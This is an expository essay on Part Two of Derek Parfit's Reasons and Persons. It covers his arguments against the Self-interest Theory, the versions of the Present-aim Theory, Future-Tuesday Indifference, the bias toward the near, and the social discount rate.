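# Parfit on Rationality and Time: Part Two of Reasons and Persons

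## The Self-interest Theory and the Present-aim Theory

Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) is a work of moral philosophy in four parts. Part One concerns self-defeating theories, Part Three personal identity, and Part Four what people owe to future generations. In Part Two, "Rationality and Time" (chapters 6 to 9), Parfit argues against the view that a rational person always does what is best for his own life as a whole. Parfit (1942–2017), a British philosopher at All Souls College, Oxford, named this view the Self-interest Theory, or S. He thought that most people had believed it for more than two thousand years, partly because they expected an afterlife or a rebirth in which wrongdoers would be punished, so that morality and self-interest never really conflicted. The philosopher Robert Merrihew Adams (1989), who agreed that S is wrong, saw its refutation as a unifying theme of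 the book's first three parts.

Parfit contrasts the Self-interest Theory, or S, with a less familiar rival, the Present-aim Theory, or P. P is a family of views on which what a person has most reason to do depends on his aims at the time of acting. Parfit uses the example of a writer named Kate to show how the two theories can conflict. Kate wants above all that her books be as good as possible, and she works so hard that she collapses with exhaustion and is depressed for a time. If she worked less, her books would be slightly worse and she would be happier. If happiness is what makes a life go well, then on S she is irrational to overwork, but on P she may have most reason to do so.

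Andrea Sauchelli's *Introduction to the Collection* counts three arguments against S in Part Two: that a person can rationally care about other things at least as much as about his own good, that S is lopsided (neutral between times but not between persons), and that caring more about some times than others may not be irrational. Parfit calls the first of these his First Argument, and it depends on exactly what S and P claim.

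### What S requires

The central claim of S is that each person has one supremely rational ultimate aim: that his own life go, for him, as well as possible. A person therefore has most reason to do whatever would be best for himself, and is irrational if he does what he believes will be worse for himself. Where outcomes are uncertain but he can put probabilities on them, he should choose the act with the greatest expected benefit. Parfit's example is an act with nine chances in ten of bringing a benefit B and one chance in ten of losing something worth twice as much. Its expected benefit is

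0.9 × B − 0.1 × 2B = 0.7B.

In this sum, a distant event may count for less only because it is less likely to happen. This temporal neutrality conflicts with the common bias toward the near, which is caring less about an event merely because it is further in the future.

S does not recommend selfishness in the everyday sense. Someone who loves his family is happier when they flourish, so what is good for them is largely good for him too. But when their good conflicts with his own, a follower of S puts his own first. Such a person is governed by what Parfit calls the bias in one's own favour, the desire that one's own life go as well as possible, whatever the effect on others.

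Parfit distinguishes three accounts of what makes a life go well. On the hedonistic theory, what is best for someone is what gives him most happiness. On the desire-fulfilment theory, it is what best fulfils his desires throughout his life. A narrower version, the Success Theory, counts only his desires about his own life. On the objective list theory, some things are good or bad for people whether or not they want them. The good things might include knowledge, the development of one's abilities and the awareness of true beauty, and the bad things might include being deceived and losing one's liberty. A hedonist will think that Kate harms herself by overworking, but a desire-fulfilment theorist may disagree, since overwork serves her strongest desire.

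Parfit does not choose between these accounts. All three count happiness as at least part of what is good for a person and pain as at least part of what is bad, and to save words he often discusses only that part. The choice affects how often S and P conflict. They are closest on the unrestricted desire-fulfilment theory, which counts every desire. Even then, under S a person should fulfil the desires of his whole life, and under P only those he has now, so the two still diverge for anyone whose strongest desires change over the years. Some writers remove this difference by defining what is best for a person as whatever he most wants when he knows the facts and thinks clearly. Parfit replies that this makes S trivial, because it becomes P under another name.

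### Three versions of P

The instrumental version of P, which is the simplest, holds that each person has most reason to do whatever would best fulfil his present desires. Only underived desires count, so if a man wants to join a library merely to meet a beautiful librarian, and a friend introduces them, he has no unfulfilled desire left. Stronger desires weigh more, though several weaker ones together can outweigh the strongest. The instrumental theorist does not criticise ends, and Parfit cites David Hume's remark that a man who would rather see the whole world destroyed than have his finger scratched does not offend against reason.

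The deliberative version replaces a person's actual desires with those he would have, at the time of acting, if he knew the relevant facts, were thinking clearly and were free from distorting influences. This excludes desires that rest on mistakes. Parfit tests this version by imagining someone who knows the facts and thinks clearly, still prefers the end of the world to a scratched finger, and has a Doomsday Machine that could end the world. On the deliberative theory, it would be rational for him to use the machine. Parfit expects many readers to think that such a preference provides no reason for acting.

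A deliberative theorist can answer that nobody who was thinking clearly would have this preference. If he makes that true by definition, he must already have decided which desires are irrational, and so has granted the objection. If he means it as a prediction about human psychology, it is hard to know whether he is right. Parfit argues that even if he is, a complete theory of rationality ought to include the claim that the preference is irrational, and should not just rely on nobody having it.

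Parfit prefers the Critical Present-aim Theory (CP). On CP, some desires are irrational in themselves and provide no good reason for acting, and there may be others that it is irrational to lack. A set of desires can also be irrational even if no single desire in it is, as when someone prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. If a person's desires pass these tests, and he knows the facts and thinks clearly, he has most reason to do what would best fulfil them. His values and moral beliefs can count as well as his desires.

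A post on the blog Philosophy, et cetera, *Reflecting on Irrational Desires* (2007), questions whether the deliberative and critical versions really differ. The doubt seems fair up to a point, because the answer depends largely on what "thinking clearly" covers. If it means only knowing the facts and making no logical errors, the two theories differ and the Doomsday Machine is a problem for the deliberative one. If it also includes seeing what is worth wanting, the deliberative theory becomes CP.

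### Can a desire be irrational in itself?

Hume's followers hold that a desire is open to criticism only when it involves some fault in belief. Their dispute with Parfit is about criticism that would stand whatever the effects of having the desire. It therefore excludes cases like Donald Hubin's example of wanting to watch the late show every night, which may be irrational because having that desire hinders more important things.

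Parfit proposes that it is irrational to desire something that is in no respect worth desiring, and even more irrational to desire something worth avoiding. He concedes that few actual desires may be irrational in this way. He does not count Thomas Nagel's imagined whim that there should be parsley on the moon as irrational, and calls it an excellent whim. He also thinks that likes and dislikes of sensations cannot be rationally criticized. Parfit loves cold showers, others hate them, and neither is mistaken. He finds his best cases of irrationality among second-order preferences about which pains and pleasures to have.

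Parfit's best-known example of an irrational pattern of concern is Future-Tuesday Indifference. A hedonist cares equally about every part of his future, except that he never cares about pains or pleasures on a future Tuesday. When Tuesday comes, he cares about them in the normal way. But when planning ahead, he would choose a painful operation on Tuesday over a much less painful one on Wednesday. He has no false beliefs. He knows that he will be the one who suffers, that the Tuesday operation will hurt more, and that Tuesday is only a name in a conventional calendar. Parfit concludes that the man is irrational because he prefers the worse of two pains for no reason.

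Since the case is bizarre, Parfit adds one closer to ordinary life. A man with a bias toward the next year cares equally about everything in the coming twelve months and half as much about everything after that, so he would choose three weeks of pain thirteen months from now over two weeks of pain eleven months from now. Parfit cannot see how a pain could matter only half as much because it will come after 53 weeks instead of 52. He compares this man to one who gives generously to flood victims within a mile of his home and nothing to those a quarter of a mile further out.

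Parfit objects that these people's concern depends on a property that is purely positional and draws an arbitrary line. The ordinary bias toward the near also depends only on position in time, but concern fades gradually, with no such line. Parfit therefore leaves open, at this stage, whether this bias is rational. Someone could judge the Tuesday man irrational and still think it reasonable to mind next year's dentist appointment less than tomorrow's.

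Sharon Street defends the Tuesday man in "In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference" (2009). She holds that a person's reasons depend on his own evaluative attitudes, so someone whose attitudes were strange but fully coherent would be making no mistake. According to an opposing post, *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), she distinguishes two readings of the case. On one, the man's preferences change at midnight, and he then regrets having booked the agonising operation. His earlier and later stages are in effect in conflict, with the earlier ones making sure that the Tuesday stage suffers. A reader may therefore be reacting to the conflict and not to the indifference. This reading also best fits Parfit's text, in which the man does mind his pain once Tuesday arrives. But a defender of P cannot put much weight on the conflict itself, since on every version of P a person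 may rationally do now what he will later have reason to undo.

In *Parfit's Ethics*, Richard Yetter Chappell points out a further limit on what the case proves. A ban on arbitrary distinctions applies to combinations of desires, so a sophisticated Humean could accept it and still hold that any single desire is rational when combined with the right others. The Tuesday man could satisfy the ban by becoming indifferent to agony on every future day, but this would make his error worse.

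Parfit addressed this point in *On What Matters* (2011), where he held that everyone has a reason to want to avoid, and to try to avoid, all future agony, whatever he happens to desire. If reasons came only from present desires, a man who did not care about his future agony would have no reason to prevent it. Parfit thought this plainly false and rejected desire-based theories for that reason. David Sobel has replied that such theories can add a principle of transfer, by which a person who will later have a reason to get something has a reason now to help bring it about. On this view, the man has a reason now to prevent his agony because he will want it to stop when it comes. Chappell doubts that the principle is in the spirit of a desire-based theory, and adds that it gives the man a reason to act but no reason to *want* to avoid the agony. Michael Smith, in *Parfit's Mistaken Metaethics*,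 maintains that Parfit's arguments against desire-based theories are mistaken.

### The First Argument

The argument against S needs less than this. It needs only the possibility of ranking desires as more or less rational, and it has three premises:

1. S is the best theory only if the bias in one's own favour is supremely rational, so that it is irrational to care as much about anything else.
2. At least one other desire is not irrational, and is no less rational than that bias. Parfit's example is the desire to do what is in the interests of others, when this is one's duty or is morally admirable.
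3. If someone knows the facts, thinks clearly, and most wants, all things considered, to fulfil such a desire, it is rational for him to fulfil it.

It follows that a person can rationally do what he knows will be worse for himself, and that S is false. In *My Heroic Death*, Parfit imagines choosing a painful death that will save several other people. This is what he most wants, with full knowledge of the facts. If he had refused, he would not have been haunted by remorse, and the rest of his life would have been well worth living. Without the detail about remorse, a defender of S could say that the sacrifice was in his interests because it spared him a wretched old age.

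Such cases also arise outside morality. A composer or an architect may want above all to produce a masterpiece, and a scientist to make some fundamental discovery. Parfit thinks these desires are no less rational than the bias in one's own favour. But he allows that some ambitions may be irrational, such as wanting to stay down a cave longer than anyone else.

A defender of S might try to avoid the first premise by saying that S is a theory about acts and does not require him to rank desires. Parfit finds this reply weak, because if the hero's desire is no less rational than self-interest, it is hard to see why acting on it should be irrational. A believer in S can accept the third premise, since he thinks that no desire meets its conditions. The argument therefore depends on the second premise, which Parfit admits he cannot prove, and he grants that the argument is not decisive.

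Parfit instead offers a choice of test cases and a reason to distrust some intuitions. Many people find S most plausible where an act affects only the agent. But in those cases, Parfit observes, doing what is best for oneself is also doing what is best for everyone concerned, so S's appeal comes from impartial benevolence. The cases that test S are those where it conflicts with morality. He adds that centuries of teaching S would have influenced people's intuitions whether or not it was true. That is reasonable, but intuitions against S may also have been taught, since people have heard self-sacrifice praised all their lives. Chappell makes the stronger point that the hero is informed, clear-headed and admirable, and that it is difficult to find any ground for calling him irrational that does not simply assume S. A determined believer in S can still call him irrational, but is then only stating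 the view, not arguing for it.

### What divides S from CP

Many people accept S because they think it irrational to neglect one's own future, and they suppose that P permits such neglect. The instrumental version does permit it, but Parfit answers that CP need not, since it can include a claim he labels CP5. This claim says that a rational person must care about his own self-interest, and care equally about all the parts of his life, but that this need not be his dominant concern. Someone who accepts CP5 can condemn the smoker who gives no thought to his old age as firmly as any believer in S. He disagrees with S only about the hero and the composer, who care about their futures even-handedly but care about something else more. If reason requires temporal neutrality, that does not support S over this version of CP.

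P also differs from what Parfit calls the Egoism of the Present, the view that only one's present well-being matters. He imagines a person in agony that will end for good if he bears it for one more minute. The person can press a button that stops it at once, but it will return within a few minutes and last fifty years. On the hedonistic form of this egoism, he should press the button, which Parfit rightly calls absurd. On P, he should do whatever would best fulfil his present desires, and nearly everyone has a strong present desire not to spend fifty years in agony.

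CP is so flexible that it may seem empty. It coincides with the instrumental theory if we add that no desire is ever irrational or rationally required, and with S if we add that the bias in one's own favour is supremely rational. Parfit accepts that every possible theory about rationality is a version of CP, and concludes that everyone should accept CP, whatever they believe. He counts this as a strength, because restating rival theories in a common form makes it easier to see what each assumes. But he rejects the instrumental version, because he thinks some patterns of concern are irrational, and also the version that coincides with S. He leaves open whether a rational person's strongest desire must be to avoid acting wrongly.

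Philip Pettit and Michael Smith, in *Parfit's P* (1997), stress that P is a class of theories and that Parfit, having rejected some versions of CP, leaves several others open. Parfit's reply answers the charge that he has asserted nothing. It also means that "accept CP" rules nothing out until someone specifies which desires are irrational and which a rational person must have, and that it is the second premise of the First Argument that rules out S. A reader could grant that premise and still deny that reasons depend on present aims. The reader might think that the hero has reason to save the others simply because their lives are worth saving, and that the hero would have had this reason even if he had not cared. In the terms of CP, the reader would be adding one more desire that a rational person must have.

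## Why Parfit thinks self-interest is an unstable middle position

In *The Methods of Ethics*, the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick noted that an egoist can ask a utilitarian why he should sacrifice his own happiness for the greater happiness of someone else. But someone can also ask the egoist why he should sacrifice a present pleasure for a greater one later. Sidgwick did not see why the egoist's principle should go unchallenged any more than the utilitarian's. Parfit thinks Sidgwick came close to a serious objection to S but failed to see its strength.

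Sidgwick's passage mixes this objection with another. He asks why, if Hume was right that the self is only a series of feelings, one part of the series should care about another part more than about anyone else's feelings. In Part Two, Parfit sets personal identity aside and relies on a simpler comparison between favouring oneself and favouring the present. The egoist favours one person, himself, much as someone who asks why he should give up a present pleasure favours one time, now. S allows people to favour themselves but not the present, so Parfit calls it a hybrid theory.

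| Theory | Neutral between persons? | Neutral between times? |
|---|---|---|
| Impartial morality | Yes | Yes |
| Self-interest Theory (S) | No | Yes |
| Present-aim Theory (P) | No | No |

A believer in S therefore has to argue against two rivals, and what he says against one may help the other. Hastings Rashdall, a utilitarian of the generation after Sidgwick, asked how anyone could reasonably take the point of view of a part once he knew the whole existed. The believer in S can answer that he is not the whole, and that the question is what it is rational for *him* to do. A believer in P can likewise reply that the question is what it is rational for him to do *now*, so he should decide from his present point of view.

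### The Appeal to Full Relativity

Parfit turns this exchange into an argument he calls the Appeal to Full Relativity, which uses two kinds of relative reason. An agent-relative reason may be a reason for only one person. On S, for example, my reason to further my own interests is a reason only for me. A time-relative reason is one a person may have at one time and lack at another. On P, reasons are relative in both ways, because they depend on what the agent wants when he acts. Other people may still share his reason if they share his aim, and he may keep it for life if his aim never changes.

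The words "I" and "now" work alike, since "I" picks out the speaker and "now" picks out the time of speaking. Someone deciding what to do always asks, "What shall I do now?" Parfit considers whether "here" belongs in the question too, and decides that it does not because a person can be in only one place at a time.

The Appeal contains a modest claim and a bold one. The modest claim is that if reasons can be relative to the agent, they can be relative to the agent at the time of acting. This would undermine one argument for S, though it would not refute S itself. The argument, which does not require ranking the bias in one's own favour above every other desire, is that a reason's force extends over time. Since I will have reason to fulfil my future desires, I already have reason to do so now. If some reasons hold only at one time, the force of reasons does not always extend over time, and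 a believer in S must find some other support.

The bold claim is that reasons must be relative to both the agent and the time, or to neither. This would refute S outright. Parfit applies it by taking a claim that contains "I", adding "now", and asking whether someone who accepts the original can reject the result. To resist impartial benevolence, a believer in S must hold that

- I can rationally ignore desires that are not mine.

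If he accepts the bold claim, he must also hold that

- I can rationally now ignore desires that are not mine now.

But S requires a person to give his future desires the same weight as his present ones, so someone who believes S cannot accept this.

Sidgwick may have resisted this line of thought because he was a hedonist. If we add "now" to the claim that I should aim for my own greatest happiness, we seem to get the absurd Egoism of the Present. Parfit replies that the Appeal does not require this, because it gives us grounds to reject the original claim about my greatest happiness. The only part of S he finds plausible is that it is not irrational to care more about what happens to oneself. The matching claim about time is that it is not irrational to care more about what is happening to oneself at present. Someone with a ghastly job to do may wish that somebody else had to do it, and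 may also wish that he were not doing it now.

The bold claim seems to threaten ordinary morality as well, because parents' special duties to their own children are relative to persons but apparently not to times. Parfit answers that my children cannot exist without being my children, so adding "now" would make no difference. When a relation can end, the special duties of ordinary morality do depend on whether it holds now. A doctor has special duties to those who are now his patients, but no such duties to former patients who have moved to another doctor.

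That answer may help S more than Parfit intends. My life cannot stop being mine while I exist, any more than my children can stop being my children. A believer in S could therefore say that the aim of making my own life go well needs no "now" either. This defence would not suit a version of S based on desires, since a person's desires change. But it seems available to a hedonist, which suggests that the bold claim needs more support than the similarity between how "I" and "now" work. Parfit says that the analogy holds only at a formal level and that particular times do not resemble particular people.

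### Past desires and future values

The modest claim is easier to support because it needs only a few examples of reasons that a person had, or will have, but does not have now. Parfit begins with past desires, addressing believers in S who also accept the desire-fulfilment theory.

Parfit imagines working for fifty years to save Venice and making regular payments to a fund for its preservation. Throughout this time his two strongest desires are that Venice be saved and that he be one of its saviours. These desires do not depend on their own persistence, since he wants the city saved even if he later stops caring. By contrast, someone who wants to swim when the moon rises may want this only if he still feels like swimming then. With only a few years left to live, Parfit develops a new passion and stops caring about Venice. If all the desires of his life count equally, and strong desires count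 for more the longer they last, the desires of those fifty years may outweigh everything he wants now or will want later. A believer in S may then have to say that it would be irrational for him to stop paying, even though he no longer wants to pay and never will again.

The believer in S might answer that a person can ignore a past desire once he has changed his mind about what is worth wanting. Parfit accepts this for desires that rest on value judgements, but many desires do not. From the age of seven until he was twenty-four, what he most wanted was to be a poet, and he wanted this even if other careers later tempted him. He then lost the desire without coming to think any less of poetry. If past desires count, he has a strong reason to write poems in middle age even though he no longer wants to, which is hard to believe. If they do not count, then it can matter when a person has a desire.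 The believer in S must then explain why future desires should weigh as much as present ones when past ones weigh nothing.

A believer in S could explain this by saying that fulfilling a desire benefits someone only if he still has the desire when it is fulfilled. Saving Venice would then not benefit the man who has lost interest in it, while fulfilling his future desires would benefit him when the time came. This rule treats all times alike, since it does not depend on when he is deciding. But it also implies that nothing that happens after a person's death can be good or bad for him. Parfit thinks the opposite view is defensible. If a flood destroyed Venice after a man had died, we could say that his life had gone less well than we had believed. But many people would accept the implication about death, and the dilemma about past desires is not a problem for them.

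The argument also does not work against hedonists. On hedonism, the past desires of the former poet and the man who tired of Venice give them no reason to act, because nothing they do now can improve their past experiences. Both cases work only against someone who thinks that fulfilling desires is itself good for us.

The example about future values comes from Nagel. A young man values sex, spontaneity, frequent risks and strong emotions. He believes that in twenty years he will value security, status, wealth and tranquillity, values he now finds worthless. If S includes the desire-fulfilment theory, he must treat both sets of values as if they were mere preferences and give them equal weight. So he should not sign a petition if it is likely enough to embarrass his conservative middle-aged self. Parfit thinks it is clearly irrational to give values one believes contemptible the same weight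 as values one believes justified.

It makes no difference if the young man expects to grow wiser. If he can foresee a particular change of mind and believes that his later view will be better justified, he has in effect already changed his mind. He might instead distrust his present certainty and ask why he should be more likely to be right now than at forty-five. Parfit takes this doubt seriously but denies that it supports S. The same doubt gives the young man reason to ask why he should be more likely to be right than other people, and so to give weight to the values of everyone who is as well placed to judge. The doubt therefore leads to neutrality between persons as well as between times.

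This example also starts from the desire-fulfilment theory. A hedonist would ask only how happy each course would make the young man at each age, and on an objective list theory he should pursue what is worth having, whatever he comes to think. But Parfit intends his lesson to apply beyond the desire-fulfilment theory, because it concerns reasons that come from a person's values and moral beliefs. Nagel suggested that such reasons could still be timeless, since the young man is trying to follow values he thinks valid at all times. Parfit replies that the best he can do is to follow the values he now believes valid.

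That is true, but it is also true of anyone who tries to follow S, who can act only on his present beliefs about his own good. Parfit says here that he is discussing what it is rational for someone to do given his beliefs, not what he has most reason to do. David Brink, in *Prospects for Temporal Neutrality* (2010), makes a similar distinction and treats prudence as primarily a theory about what people have reason to do given the facts. On that understanding, the young man's case shows that his judgement about his reasons will change, but not that the reasons themselves will.

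### The charge of self-defeat

Defenders of S can also object to P. Nagel argued that if reasons depend on present desires, I may have reason to do now what I know I will later have reason to undo, and even to lay traps for my future self. Parfit gives an example in which P seems to defeat itself. At each moment he will best achieve his aims if he wastes no energy on being tidy, but because he is never tidy, he achieves less at every moment than he otherwise would. If he followed S and did what would best fulfil his desires over his whole life, he would better fulfil even the desires he has at each time.

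Parfit answers that S has the same feature between people. Two prisoners must each decide whether to confess, and neither can influence the other. If either keeps silent, he saves the other ten years in prison but adds two years to his own sentence. If both keep silent, each serves eight fewer years than if both confess. Yet on S each should confess, because confessing saves him two years whatever the other does. A community that followed S could therefore serve its members' interests less well than one that followed some version of morality.

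A believer in S will say that this is no fault, because S is a theory about what each individual should do, and each prisoner does better for himself by confessing. Parfit accepts this defence but argues that it also works for P, which is a theory about what a person should do at each time. Someone who acts on P always does what best achieves his aims at the time. A believer in S who insists that a theory must succeed over a whole life has to explain why it need not also succeed over a whole group.

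In practice the conflicts are milder than the talk of traps suggests, because most people care about their own futures and want many of the same things from year to year. Parfit also credits Gilbert Harman with pointing out that even someone who cared nothing for his future would do well to avoid thwarting his later aims. He is more likely to get what he wants now if he chooses a course that his later self will have no reason to undo.

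Duncan MacIntosh, in *Prudence and the Reasons of Rational Persons* (2001), defends desire-based reasons differently, by arguing that a rational person's present and future values cannot conflict in the ways that Nagel's objection requires. Suppose someone has a complete and consistent ranking of outcomes. He should keep his present preferences if keeping them makes him more likely to get what he prefers, and replace them only when replacing them would serve them better, as when other people will help him only if he comes to care about keeping agreements. This rule removes many conflicts between earlier and later selves, but it is strict. The man who tires of Venice has dropped a desire when keeping it would have helped to fulfil it, so by MacIntosh's standard he seems to have made a mistake. On Parfit's view he has merely become interested in something else, which seems closer to how we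 ordinarily judge such changes.

### Are other times like other people?

The reply that S is in the same position as P works only if my relation to myself at other times is like my relation to other people in the ways that matter. Parfit supports the comparison with examples about belief and preference. Different people can rationally hold beliefs that contradict each other, and so can one person at different times. Circular preferences are likewise irrational only if one person has them all at once.

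These examples show that some requirements of consistency apply to a person at a single time. The two sides dispute whether prudence is another such requirement. The examples also leave out that I bear the loss when I frustrate my own later aims, while I need not be any worse off when I drop a belief I held last year.

Robert Nozick suggested to Parfit an objection of this kind. Every later time in my life will at some point be "now" for me, but no other person will ever be "me". Parfit admits that this has some force, but if the comparison with other people fails, he can still rely on the version of CP that requires equal concern for one's whole life.

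Brink develops the difference into a justification of S's neutrality between times. Prudence often requires a sacrifice now for a greater good later, as with unpleasant preventive dental care. We can justify the sacrifice to the person who makes it, because he will receive the benefit. If he makes the same sacrifice for a stranger, the stranger's benefit does not compensate him. Nozick, John Rawls and others objected on these grounds that utilitarianism ignores the separateness of persons by balancing one person's losses against another's gains as if they fell within a single life. Brink can therefore accept that prudence is a hybrid and still give a reason for the combination. He also notes that one could instead keep the parallel and care about how benefits are spread over the stages of a life as well as about their total.

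A later benefit to me seems able to compensate me for a sacrifice I make now, in a way that a benefit to a stranger cannot. This is the best available answer to the bold claim, since it gives a substantive reason to treat persons and times differently. But it shows only that a sacrifice can be reasonable when the same person gains later, which does not establish S. To call the man who dies to save several others irrational, a believer in S must add that a sacrifice is irrational whenever the person who makes it is not compensated, and the First Argument denies that. Moreover, Nozick's complaint was about forcing burdens on someone for the good of others, whereas this man chooses his sacrifice.

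Part Three of the book adds a separate argument based on personal identity. It holds that a person's psychological connections to himself decades from now are weaker than his connections to himself tomorrow, and that it is not irrational for his concern to weaken with them. In *Comments*, a reply to critics, Parfit (1986) used the same view of persons to suggest that compensation between moments of one life is as problematic as compensation between different people. If that is right, it weakens Brink's justification. But it also makes the case against S depend on a disputed theory of persons, which the arguments of Part Two were meant not to need.

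The attack from two sides also depends on P being a credible rival. In *Why Should I Be Moral?* (1986), an Oxford thesis that Parfit supervised, Brad Hooker disputes some of the arguments for P. He then argues that moral requirements give people reasons whether or not they want to be moral, and concludes that, if they do, P is false. This does little to help S, since Hooker also suggests that moral reasons sometimes outweigh self-interested ones, though he reluctantly denies that they always do.

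Parfit can answer that, on CP, if reason requires a certain desire, a person has a reason to fulfil it even if he does not have it. CP can therefore make room for the moral reasons that Hooker describes. But a reason that does not depend on what I now want does not lapse when my aims change. If CP also requires me to care equally about every part of my own life, it gives me a reason that is relative to me yet holds at all times, and the bold claim forbids that combination. It is hard to see how Parfit can keep both the bold claim and this requirement, which is his fallback.

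## Caring less about the further future

Many people who reject S when it conflicts with morality still think that a rational person gives equal weight to every part of his own future. Parfit asked how a believer in S could defend even this claim. He raised the question in *Rationality and Time*, a paper he read to the Aristotelian Society in 1983, and in chapter 8 of the book. S seems strongest as a criticism of people who neglect their own futures, so if it failed here, it would be completely defeated.

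The attitude in dispute is the bias toward the near, which is caring less about something merely because it is further in the future. Someone who cares less about next year's holiday than next week's because he may fall ill before then is allowing for uncertainty, as S tells him to. He has the bias only if he would still care less about the later holiday when he was just as sure of getting it. Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, thought the value of a future pleasure depends partly on its nearness, as well as its certainty. The American philosopher C. I. Lewis thought the bias too clearly irrational to be worth discussing.

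### Why some preferences reverse

David Hume noticed that when he planned a year ahead he always resolved to prefer the greater good, but that as the time approached "a new inclination to the present good springs up". In Parfit's example, he decides that in five minutes he will wrench a plaster off his leg, preferring a moment's agony to the long discomfort of easing it off hair by hair, but he changes his mind when the time comes.

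Parfit's explanation is that people discount the near future more steeply than the distant future, which economists call hyperbolic discounting. In one simple formula, a reward of size A due in t months has a present value of A/(1 + 2t). Exponential discounting instead multiplies the value by the same factor, such as 0.7, for every month of delay. Suppose a hyperbolic discounter and an exponential discounter can each have either 60 units of enjoyment in May or 100 in June.

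| Judged in | Hyperbolic: 60 in May | Hyperbolic: 100 in June | Exponential: 60 in May | Exponential: 100 in June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 12 | 14.3 | 29.4 | 34.3 |
| April | 20 | 20 | 42 | 49 |
| May | 60 | 33.3 | 60 | 70 |

In March both people count a unit in June as worth about 70% of a unit in May. By May the hyperbolic discounter counts a unit in June as worth only a third of a unit in May, so he takes the 60. The exponential discounter still counts it as worth about 70%, so he waits for the 100, as he had planned.

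Parfit remarks that because the exponential discounter's preferences never reverse, he may wrongly believe that he has no discount rate. His rate is severe. He would choose 60 units now over 85 next month, and he values 100 units a year away at less than 2 today. A critic who objects only to changes of mind has therefore not objected to the bias itself, because a person can be biased toward the near without ever changing his mind.

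People also often do the opposite, getting pains over with and saving pleasures for later. When he was ten, Parfit resolved always to eat the marzipan on his cake last. He thinks such choices are compatible with a bias toward the near, because people also like to have their pleasures ahead of them and their pains behind them, and this preference can outweigh the bias. Suppose a hospital will have new equipment in a year that halves the pain of a treatment, and a patient cares half as much about events a year away. The pain of the delayed treatment then matters to him only a quarter as much as the pain of treatment now. He may still choose the more painful treatment now to avoid a year of dread.

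Plato blamed the bias on a failure of imagination, and the economist A. C. Pigou blamed a defect in our "telescopic faculty". If they were right about everyone, the bias would disappear once people thought clearly, and the deliberative version of P would give it no weight. Parfit proposes a test in which a volunteer must decide whether a certain pleasure is worth a certain pain. The volunteer will take a pill that makes him forget his decision, so that anticipation plays no part. He imagines both experiences as vividly as he can before he learns when they would happen. The experimenters then tell him that the pain would be immediate and the pleasure a year away, and he decides, narrowly, that he would rather have neither. They then correct themselves and say that the pleasure would be immediate and the pain a year away. Parfit thinks the volunteer would probably now accept both.

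Parfit did not run this test. He relied on his certainty that a pleasure would not seem less vivid to him if he learned it would be postponed. That is weak evidence about people in general, but his argument requires only that someone could think clearly and still have the bias.

### Proximus

Parfit names this imaginary person Proximus. He cares more about his nearer future simply because it is nearer, although he knows the facts and thinks clearly, and he often postpones a pain knowing that this will make it much worse. He acts against his own interests on every plausible theory of self-interest. Parfit also stipulates that Proximus does not regret his bias. Self-interested people do not usually regret theirs, and CP might give less weight to a desire someone wishes he did not have.

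A believer in S might tell Proximus that the first rule of rationality is never to knowingly choose the worse option. Proximus can accept this rule when two pains differ only in how bad they are. But the pains he chooses between also differ in when they come, and he chooses the worse one only when its being further away matters more to him now than its being worse.

The believer in S must therefore explain why distance in time should not count. The obvious explanation is that a later pain will hurt just as much when it comes. Parfit calls this by far the best objection to the bias toward the near, but he says a believer in S cannot use it. Another person's pain also hurts just as much as one's own, yet S allows people to prefer a severe pain for a stranger to a mild one for themselves. Proximus can ask why he may not consider when a pain will be felt if a believer in S may consider who will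 feel it.

Parfit finds two claims mixed together in the reply that a later pain will be just as painful *to me*, while a stranger's pain will not hurt me at all. One is that a later pain is no less painful, which is equally true of a stranger's pain. The other is that a later pain is still mine. This is true, but it shows only that time and personal identity are different things, not that identity matters and time does not.

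This argument removes one defence of S but leaves room for others. The most promising is Brink's point that a later benefit can compensate a person for an earlier sacrifice. If Proximus accepted the mild pain now, escaping the worse pain later would compensate him. Proximus will say that this compensation is too far in the future to be worth it. To answer him, Brink has to measure compensation by giving all times equal weight, which Proximus does not accept.

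### The appeal to later regret

A believer in S might instead argue that, when the postponed pain arrives, Proximus will wish he had not cared so much about the near future, and that it is irrational to do what one knows one will regret.

Parfit first points out that Proximus will regret only the bias he had in the distant past. He will not regret his present bias, which is always the one he acts on. Similarly, a self-interested man regrets other people's self-interest when he suffers from it, but not his own. For a while after each postponement, Proximus will even be glad that he was biased, because he will be enjoying the benefit.

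The believer in S can reply that the later regret will be greater than the earlier gladness, because postponing the pain made it worse. Proximus agrees with this from an impartial point of view. But he is not impartial about his future, and the gladness counts for more with him because it is nearer. If his critic says that it is irrational to be partial, the criticism also applies to anyone who favours himself over other people.

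Proximus relies on his bias to defend it here, so he has given nobody else a reason to share it. He does not need to give one, because his critic was trying to prove him irrational, and the appeal to regret proves this only to someone who already thinks that all times should count equally.

Even if some other argument defeats Proximus, Parfit denies that it would establish S. Someone who accepts the version of CP that includes CP5, and so requires equal concern for one's whole life, can use the same argument and still think it rational to sacrifice oneself for others.

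The appeal to regret does not work well against this version either. Parfit imagines borrowing a large sum to help some people in great distress, knowing that he must spend years in a job he detests to repay it. Later he meets a second group, who have no greater claim to his help but whose distress is now more vivid to him. He cannot borrow again, and he regrets the first loan. His act was against his interests and he regrets it, but it was not irrational given what he most wanted when he acted.

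### Discounting in public policy

Governments can also discount the future by applying a social discount rate, a yearly percentage by which later benefits and harms count for less in public decisions. Economists commonly used 5% or 10% when Parfit was writing. In *An Attack on the Social Discount Rate*, Parfit (1981) drew on a longer paper about energy policy to argue that such a rate is unjustified, and he expanded the case in Appendix F of *Reasons and Persons*. He objects to discounting the benefits and harms themselves, including deaths, but not to discounting sums of money for inflation.

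Parfit is much firmer here than he is about Proximus, who himself bears the pains he postpones. Most public policies affect children and people not yet born, so how much their interests should count is a moral question. A reader can consistently think Proximus perfectly rational and condemn a government that gives less weight to other people's later deaths, as Proximus does to his own later pains.

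Parfit examines six arguments for a social discount rate. One, the argument from democracy, is that if most citizens care less about the further future, their government should too. He answers that this bears only on whether a government may overrule its voters, not on whether the voters are right. For example, majority support for an aggressive war would not make the war just.

The other five arguments appeal to probability, opportunity costs, the greater wealth of later people, excessive sacrifice and special relations. Each concerns a factor that can matter morally and often varies with distance in time. Parfit replies to all five that we should count the factor directly, because it corresponds only roughly to distance in time. The people we owe most to also tend to live near us, yet nobody proposes a discount rate for distance in space.

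Parfit accepts that we should discount predictions that are more likely to be false, as predictions about the distant future often are. But he argues that if a predicted death does occur, its date is no reason to care about it less. His example is nuclear waste, which can stay dangerous for thousands of years. At a discount rate of 5% a year, he writes, one death next year counts for more than a billion deaths in 400 years, a conclusion he calls outrageous.

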